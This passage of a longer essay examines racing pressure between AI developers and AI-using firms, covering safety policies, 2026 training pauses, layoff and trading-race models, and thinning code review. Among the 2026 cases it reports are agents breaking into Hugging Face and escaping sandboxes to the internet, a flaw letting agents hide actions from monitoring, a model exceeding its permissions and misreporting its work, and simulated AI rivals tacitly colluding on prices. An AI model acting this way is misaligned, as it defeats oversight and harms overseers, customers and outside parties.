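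Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. But rivals, customers and employees can't hold the company to an optional pause.

### How one defection can spread

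Suppose five companies have equally capable models, each with safeguards that block 95 per cent of attempts to get help with a weapon. One then releases a model that blocks only 50 per cent. If the other four all had OpenAI's clause, each could go down to 55 per cent and still be more protective than the defector. If the defector later went down to 20 per cent, the others could follow it again. The clause would keep each company more protective than the defector, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum.

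OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, and it would if the companies applied it to all of their changes together. It could fail if each company considered only its own change. Suppose the careless model creates a 10 per cent chance of a successful attack each year, and four other companies each add one percentage point by loosening their safeguards. Each could reasonably call one point on top of ten too small to matter, yet together they raise the chance to 14 per cent. The loosening might also persist after the first defector restores its safeguards, because each of the other four could still cite the remaining three as justification.

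Anthropic's rule differs from OpenAI's when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which Anthropic admits will often be the case. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards in place until it confirms that a rival has defected. Anthropic has to delay only when it has good evidence that it is ahead or that all its competitors are careful, so it has not promised to delay while it is unsure.

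The same is true when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is close to what the leader does in that model. The promise that applies when all competitors are careful would suit an assurance game, but one careless company among several competitors is enough to release Anthropic from it.

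The frameworks can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and it could adopt at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a risk others already create, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and say what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision. These procedures would make it embarrassing to loosen standards, which may be enough to deter the company in marginal cases.

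### The case for not stopping alone

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a successful careful company leads others to raise their standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices led them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

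There is some evidence of the influence that Amodei describes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's. But a company that copies another's safeguards can also copy its exceptions. Anthropic's footnote about less careful rivals appeared four months before Google DeepMind's condition and six months before OpenAI's clause, though this doesn't prove that either company copied it.

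In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best available safety is inadequate. Amodei partly concedes the point, accepting that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

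Whether a lone pause would make things worse depends on what the careful company contributes by continuing to develop AI. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduces the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's argument holds only if the safety research and political influence it would lose by pausing are worth more than such a reduction. They may be, but the company hasn't published an estimate of either.

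### Less time for testing

Reporters have found several cases of companies shortening their safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after GPT-4o came out. That would link the shorter tests to a rival's event, but the claim comes from unnamed insiders.

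The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that staff and outside testers had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, down from months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Criddle's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter tests. OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, said that it had evaluated o3, one of these models, in a relatively short time.

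OpenAI's framework, published four days after Criddle's article, gives a technical reason for the faster schedule. New methods for improving a model's reasoning had let the company produce better models with less training, so it was releasing them more often and needed tests that could keep up. Automated tests may well find in a day what used to take people a month, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to write a test for. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that this limitation matters.

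Testing can also fall behind without anyone shortening it. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biological work, but by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. In October 2024, the company had lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because, the company said, the shorter deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This probably improved each evaluation, but it also meant that a model could change for longer between them.

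More recent evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then began rewriting its framework and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs. A company that always matched its least careful rival wouldn't accept that cost. It is hard to say how much OpenAI acted out of caution and how much it acted to repair its reputation.

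### Were rivals really the cause?

The companies themselves cite rivals as a reason for changing their written rules. Anthropic wrote that a "collective action problem" drove the change to its policy. But it added that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued in July. So Anthropic loosened its rules because of what it expected rivals to do, and OpenAI seems to have rushed out ChatGPT for the same reason.

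In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic gave a longer list of reasons. Its tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged the highest level of security against theft by foreign governments "currently not possible".

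None of these is directly about competitors, and a company with no competitors would face the first and the last as well. But if a safeguard was impossible, such a company could wait until it became possible, as the old policy required. Anthropic changed the policy instead, and that decision needs an explanation such as rivalry or lost revenue. The political climate is also connected to competition, but between countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying in September 2026 that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause."

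Pressure from rivals is harder to separate from the desire for revenue, since losing customers to a rival is one of the main ways a company loses revenue. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, said publicly that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Both men know the company from the inside, but neither statement is evidence of what it would have done without competitors.

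A company's response to rules that would also bind its rivals is better evidence of its motives. If it lowers its standards only because others might undercut it, it should welcome a law that holds everyone to the higher standard. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, rivalry can't be OpenAI's only motive, unless it expected the audits to burden it more than its competitors or objected to having different rules in each state. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require.

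## What happens when one company holds a model back?

AI companies held models back several times in 2026 while their rivals carried on. If deploying were always the better choice for a company, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, we would expect none of them to have held back. These cases give some idea of what a company loses by holding back and how much time this gains, though most of them lasted only weeks.

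### The cases of 2026

In April, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The organisations could use it to repair their own systems before hackers had anything as good.

OpenAI slowed down in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also slowed down because its next flagship, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

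OpenAI had already announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk, and reported that OpenAI's safety framework required the slowdown. So the framework had some effect, although critics have said it barely commits the company to anything.

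OpenAI continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had postponed. It released Astra to a limited set of organisations in early September, about four weeks after the announcement, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised paying subscribers access within days. Most customers didn't get the model's help with advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a small group of testers would get this first, and more defenders would get it later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

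Other companies had similar accidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google as well as OpenAI. For several weeks in the summer, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings where models practise. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series, citing safety and security.

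OpenAI had to pause again on 20 September because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and its own use of them for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The large training run had restarted only 23 days before this second pause. OpenAI had spent the first pause, which lasted two weeks, strengthening the barriers around its training systems, but that was evidently not enough. Since October it has trained these models without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

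During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). This time no customer got the model. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site Origo, suggests that the problem came partly from improving the model's ability to work independently and keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use tools it had no permission to use.

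The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on when in October it would have come out.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next flagship, announced on 30 November, is different because no accident prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives his reasons in more detail. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay could get longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. In early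 December, the delay and Anthropic's pause on general releases were still in force.

### How much time does a delay buy?

A delay protects the public only until someone else offers the same capability with weaker safeguards. If a company withholds a model for six months and a careless rival catches up after two, the public gets two months of protection. During the other four, the company gives up sales but achieves little by waiting.

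The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether advanced models can complete a simulated attack on a computer network. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in May, so Anthropic's lead on this test was about a month.

That probably understates the protection, because OpenAI's models have their own safeguards, so a hacker can't use them freely. Open-weight models are a bigger worry, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. The Institute puts two leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar skill would have been due between August and November. The gap could be shorter or longer for any particular kind of attack.

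Amodei's estimates are similar. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, which is why he calls the delay "very substantial".

Even several months may not be long for defenders. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until developers release a corrected version and people install it. While testing its own defences in the second pause, OpenAI discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a correction since February, before anyone knew that the error was a security problem. But Brotli's developers released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw, so people who used the existing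 release were exposed for more than six months after the correction was made.

The number of flaws is also a problem. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei thinks the rest of the industry has flaws on a similar scale. A hospital or a small software company could hardly fix a fraction of that number in the month between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In six months, it might at least fix the most dangerous ones.

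For this reason, a limited release can protect people better than withholding a model completely. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, defenders would have been just as exposed when other developers caught up, because they would have had no chance to use it first. But with a limited release, somebody with access could misuse the model or let it leak.

A company can also use the time to repair its own systems. In the second pause, OpenAI had its agents attack the barriers around its training systems. ANI reports that the agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then closed the gaps they had found. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a separate review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses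 that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October.

A delay of weeks is long enough for repairs like these, but it may do very little about the larger danger. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. Gan's calculation that one lab's restraint would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 18 points also assumes that the lab stays slow for years.

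### What does it cost the company?

Both companies say holding back was expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Eadicicco reports that Amodei called his company's delays costly. It is hard to estimate an amount of money from either statement.

Rivals kept releasing models while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan website hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, roughly when OpenAI had planned to be selling Astra. Anthropic also updated its top models that autumn. A business that wanted the best available AI in October could buy from a rival instead of waiting for OpenAI.

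But OpenAI kept releasing other models. On 29 September, just as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. It extended GPT-6 to more users in early October and released GPT-6.1 Terra at the end of the month. When GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, OpenAI said that it beat the most powerful version of Anthropic's Fable on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, then, a few weeks without a new flagship hadn't put it behind.

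Investors don't seem to have been deterred. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though it had postponed its stock market listing until the following year. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, eleven days before it announced its delay. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's shares were up 8 per cent on the day it announced the delay.

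That rise may have had little to do with safety. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs and that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Investors may have concluded that Anthropic was about to take business from those companies.

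It is also too early to know how much the delay will hurt Anthropic. Its current models remain on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so its existing customers lose nothing for now. The harm will come later, if a rival has something better by the time the next model would have been ready. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could wait six weeks more easily than a company that was running out of money.

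### A model can be useful before anyone can buy it

A company loses less by withholding a model from customers if it can still use the model for its own research. Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker. In a hypothetical case where a new model makes a company's researchers 20 per cent more productive, a company that uses it internally for 60 days before releasing it gains 12 days' worth of extra progress while appearing to wait.

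Holding a model back might even speed up the company's work on the next one. Serving customers takes a lot of computing power, and a lab that postpones a popular product can use some of that power for research instead. Outsiders would still be safer from misuse of the withheld model, but the next, more dangerous one could arrive sooner. So a limited release like that of Mythos Preview may do a lot for computer security without slowing the race.

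OpenAI can also learn from a model it never sells. It may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra to train later models, Origo reports, so shelving the product didn't necessarily waste the work. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). As models get better at this work, a company gains more from using one internally while withholding its release.

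Pausing training is a more serious sacrifice than postponing a release, because it delays the next model as well as the current one. When OpenAI paused training in September, it also stopped using its frontier models internally, and it gave up more per day than it would have by postponing a release.

Anthropic is trying out a limit on internal use. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait gives people some time to study a model before the company uses it to build a successor, but it is less than a quarter of the 60 days Amodei proposes as the legal minimum.

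### Can a company afford to hold back?

Companies can hold back powerful AI despite competitive pressure. The best evidence is that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and OpenAI held back Astra's cyber features, though the people most at risk were potential hacking victims who had never bought either product. Both companies gave up sales partly to protect these outsiders, which a company that ignored externalities wouldn't do. They also had selfish reasons, since a disastrous attack that investigators traced to one of their models would have badly hurt their business.

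OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, even though it withheld the model from everyone. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is a bad product, and often harms the paying customer first, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. The summer's training pauses and OpenAI's second pause are also weaker evidence, because they followed security failures that the companies could hardly have ignored.

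Anthropic's November delay could prove the most important case, because no accident had prompted it and Google and OpenAI were releasing new models at the time. But the delay is not over, and six weeks is still less than the few months that Amodei says usually separate the leading companies. OpenAI's pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and it released its next flagship at most seven weeks late. These cases suggest that a rich company can hold a model back if the delay is shorter than the time a rival needs to overtake it. It is much harder to know whether the company could hold back for a year while customers left for a better model, and Anthropic may face a version of that question if it isn't satisfied with its safety work in January.

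## Do companies that only use AI come under the same pressure?

In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses the case to introduce a model in which companies keep replacing workers even though this hurts all the companies.

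A company can feel this pressure without building any AI itself. Suppose a cautious company takes in $100 million a year, makes $5 million in profit and spends $20 million on customer support. If a similar rival halves its own support bill with AI, the rival can cut prices by 10 per cent and still make its old profit. The cautious company can't match that cut without turning its $5 million profit into a $5 million loss. The rival might instead spend the $10 million on higher salaries or pay it to shareholders, and the cautious company would lose staff or investors. Speed can also create pressure, because a lender that approves loans in a minute will win customers from one that takes two days.

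A frontier developer that falls behind may need months of research to catch up, but a company that only uses AI can usually buy whatever its rival bought. It may still take a while to benefit. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company and found that their output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. The models also improved over that period, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gain came from developers learning to use them. If much of it did, a company that waits for its rivals to find the mistakes will be behind for some time after it starts.

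### When every firm replaces its workers

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, N identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how many of its tasks to give to AI. Automating a task saves s, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI. But the worker who did the task was also a customer. If w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that the worker recovers from a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's product, then each automated task destroys demand worth

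ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms split the industry's sales equally, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of the loss and its rivals bear the rest.

If s = 1, ℓ = 3, N = 5 and all tasks are equally easy to automate, each automated task costs every firm 0.6 in sales. The firm that automates the task also saves 1, so it gains 0.4 overall. The table shows the change in one firm's profit per task.

| | Other four keep their workers | Other four automate |
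|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −2.4 |
| Firm automates | +0.4 | −2.0 |

Automating is worth 0.4 more in both columns, so all five firms do it and each loses 2 per task. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though the model assumes that all the firms understand it perfectly.

The harm here is lost demand, and the AI works as intended, but the problem has the same structure as the race between developers. Each of these firms counts only a fifth of the damage it does, much as each of the three labs in Gan's model counts only a third of the benefit when it slows down. More competitors make the problem worse here too. With three firms or fewer, no firm gains by automating, because its share of the lost demand is at least as large as its saving. With a hundred firms, each one counts a loss of only 0.03 and has a net gain of 0.97.

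The numbers in this example only work if AI costs at least two thirds as much as the worker. When a worker loses his job, the industry can't lose more than his wage, so a loss of 3 means the wage is at least 3. AI saves only 1 of that, so it must cost at least 2. If AI were free, the saving would be the whole wage, and the owners as a group couldn't lose by automating, though the workers still would.

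In the paper's own example, AI is cheaper, at 30 per cent of the wage. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product and recover 30 per cent of any pay they lose. Automating a task then saves a firm 0.7 of a wage (s) and reduces demand for the industry's product by 0.35 of a wage (ℓ), so some automation is good for the owners. How much is good for them depends on how quickly tasks get harder to automate, since the example assumes that each extra task is harder than the last. If k measures that rise in difficulty and N is the number of firms, a firm acting alone automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the firms' combined profit is highest at (s − ℓ)/k. With a great many firms and k equal to one wage, they automate 70 per cent of tasks, although they would earn more at 35 per cent. So the pressure can make firms automate too much even when some automation benefits their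 owners.

AI that produces more than a person would at the same task widens this gap. Each firm hopes the extra output will take sales from its rivals, but they all expand together, so no firm's share grows. Customers get more for their money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their model's measure of welfare leaves this benefit out.

### What would stop them

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies, and only one closes the gap completely. Two of the others, a profit tax and a universal basic income, don't affect the decision to automate. A profit tax takes the same fraction of profits whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A universal basic income protects people's living standards, but it raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates.

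Retraining helps more, because workers who find new jobs keep spending. If retraining replaced all the lost income, ℓ would be zero and the externality would disappear. Giving workers a share of profits also narrows the gap, but no firm would do this voluntarily. With five firms, a firm gets back at most 20 cents in extra sales for each dollar of profit it shares.

An agreement between firms faces the same problem, because each firm still gains 0.4 per task by automating. Even a deal between just two of the five would benefit both if it could be enforced. If they kept their workers while the other three automated, each of the two would lose 1.8 per task instead of 2. But either could cut its loss to 1.4 by breaking the deal and automating, and its partner would have trouble noticing, because firms can't easily see how their rivals organise their work.

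The remedy that works is a tax on each automated task, equal to the damage that automating it does to the other firms. This is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 2.4 in the example. A firm that automated alone would save 1, lose 0.6 in sales and pay 2.4 in tax, so it would keep its workers. The government would need to know how much each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad to avoid the tax.

It is doubtful how far any of this applies to real companies. The model has a single industry and a single period, and it initially assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. If they spend some, the gap shrinks but usually doesn't close. It is also hard to think of an industry whose workers spend half their income on what it sells. Laid-off bank clerks mostly stop buying things other than banking, so the damage falls on shops and restaurants rather than on rival banks.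 Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a single-industry model therefore understates the problem. That may be right for the economy as a whole, but the model leaves out central banks, which usually respond to falling demand by cutting interest rates.

The researchers describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. If the trap did close, we would expect profits to fall in the same industries that were laying off many people.

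### A race for millionths of a second

Share trading is a better-measured example of companies having to keep up with their rivals' machines. When the price of a contract rises in Chicago, offers to sell related shares elsewhere are briefly too cheap. Fast trading firms race to buy at the old price, while whoever made the offer races to cancel it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for speed so that others can't trade on its outdated prices, and the cost reaches investors through worse prices.

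Ordinary trading records contain only successful orders, so they leave out the traders who lost a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all of the about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They counted a race whenever at least two participants competed for the same share at the same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

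The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner was most often ahead by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of the trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total prize at £60 million a year in the UK and, much less certainly, at $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). Ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 per cent.

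These figures measure what the firms were racing for. They don't include what the firms spent on speed or show whether any would have preferred to stay slow. Computers have also made trading much cheaper overall, so the waste is part of a change that helped investors.

Speed in these races is almost purely a positional good, meaning its value depends on having more of it than others. If every firm became twice as fast, each would win the same share of races as before. Most business uses of AI aren't like this, because a program that finds errors in a company's accounts is useful even if every rival has one. Companies therefore probably waste less by matching each other's AI than the trading race suggests.

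The race for speed between trading firms shows that such a race can go on for a long time. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), more competition between the firms only raised the speed they needed. About a decade earlier, economists had proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then process them together, so that being slightly faster would no longer matter. No major exchange had adopted this by 2024. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms profiting from the races have good reason to keep the present system.

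Companies might also gain together by handing decisions to AI, at their customers' expense. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) used language models to set production and investment for several simulated rivals. The models held production down without being told to cooperate, which kept prices and profits above the competitive level. If this happened in real markets, rivals that all used AI this way wouldn't have a collective-action problem, but their customers would pay higher prices.

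### When checking becomes the main cost

Nobody can approve a trade that takes a few millionths of a second. In slower work, people can still check what AI produces, but skipping the check becomes more tempting.

Suppose a law firm spends $400 on drafting a contract and $100 on having a second lawyer check it. A rival that skips the check can charge 20 per cent less. Now suppose AI drafts the contract for $10. The check still costs $100 out of a total of $110, so a rival that skips it can charge about 90 per cent less. The careful firm will have to persuade its clients that the check is worth ten times the price of the draft. If clients can't judge that, the firm will be under heavy pressure to drop the check or leave it to another AI.

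The company that He and colleagues studied moved partly in this direction. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, the company was getting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 per cent of them. The number of people reviewing them had grown only by a factor of 1.5.

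The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented on 39 per cent of pull requests before and 21 per cent afterwards, and approved most of the others without comment.

These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they did more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

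He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have been good enough, or many of the human reviews may never have achieved much. But these measures would miss faults nobody had noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain in a few years, and the researchers say they can't rule out such problems.

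We also don't know whether competition contributed to the pressure that He and colleagues documented, which came from the company's own management. Managers may set such targets because they fear their competitors, but they would want cheaper software even if they had none. The company also had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound rather than as typical.

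Evidence from other organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People at these organisations still reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests written without AI, and the rate for those written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the reviews became less detailed. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per line of AI-assisted code as they had written per line of code in early 2024. For code written without AI, the figure was 46 per cent.

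*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made jointly by a person and an AI in open-source projects, where volunteers often write the software and give it away, were accepted without an explicit review. Many of these projects have no sales to lose, so people seem willing to skip reviews even without competition. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams start using AI to review code simply because they have too much of it to read. Competition would make this worse by discouraging companies from slowing down to let their reviewers catch up. If this happened in enough companies at once, people could gradually lose control of whole industries.

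### Most companies are not there yet

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), only 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. If competition forced companies to use AI, we would expect nearly all of them to be using it by now. The figures aren't comparable with those from before November 2025, because the survey used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

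But AI use varies widely between firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the same survey, found that 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI. A big bank competes with other big banks rather than with hairdressers or roofing companies, so it could be under strong pressure even though four fifths of American businesses manage without AI.

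Few companies have made cuts like Block's. Bonney and colleagues report that AI had reduced employment in only 2 per cent of firms, and that 66 per cent of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. The trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe requires companies to replace many more workers than this.

The advantage a rival gets from AI also seems to be small so far. The Japanese technology site @IT, in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the companies used some form of AI, 89 per cent of the executives said it had had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, it had raised sales per employee by 0.29 per cent. An advantage that small wouldn't let a rival cut its prices by 10 per cent, and a cautious company would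 hardly notice it.

This could change quickly, since the survey ended in January 2026 and asked about years when AI was much weaker. But the executives expected a gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is still modest. Heavy use of AI can also be expensive. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while each developer's output rose about 1.7 times. A company that matches a rival's output in this way may still make less profit.

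Small businesses report more benefit. In a survey by the payments news site PYMNTS, 57 per cent of those with growing revenue used AI frequently, compared with 29 per cent of those with flat revenue. PYMNTS warns in *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* that this doesn't establish that AI caused the growth. A growing business may have more money and more reason to try new tools. Some of the pressure also comes from customers rather than rivals. Businesses that used AI frequently estimated that they lost 7 per cent of their revenue to customers who used AI instead of hiring them.

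Holding back can attract customers. In the same survey, 23 per cent of small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14 per cent were earning money by fixing what AI had produced. This demand resembles the demand for safety that can slow a race between developers, and both are weaker when customers can't check what they are buying. Customers can easily tell whether a person answers the phone, for example, but not whether a person read the code behind the company's website.

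Carelessness may matter as much as competition at this stage. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. They aren't typical, but 74 per cent of those who used AI had no formal policy on how their employees could use it. Writing such a policy costs very little, so a rival's lower prices can hardly explain why they didn't have one.

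A pause by the frontier developers wouldn't necessarily relieve the pressure on companies that use their products. An opinion article in The National argues that most businesses are far from making full use of the AI they already have, and that a slowdown would give them time to learn to use it properly. They could use that time to train their staff and improve their checks. But a company that wanted to undercut its rivals could use it to replace more workers and drop more reviews, relying on models already on sale.

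## Do individuals have to match each other's AI?

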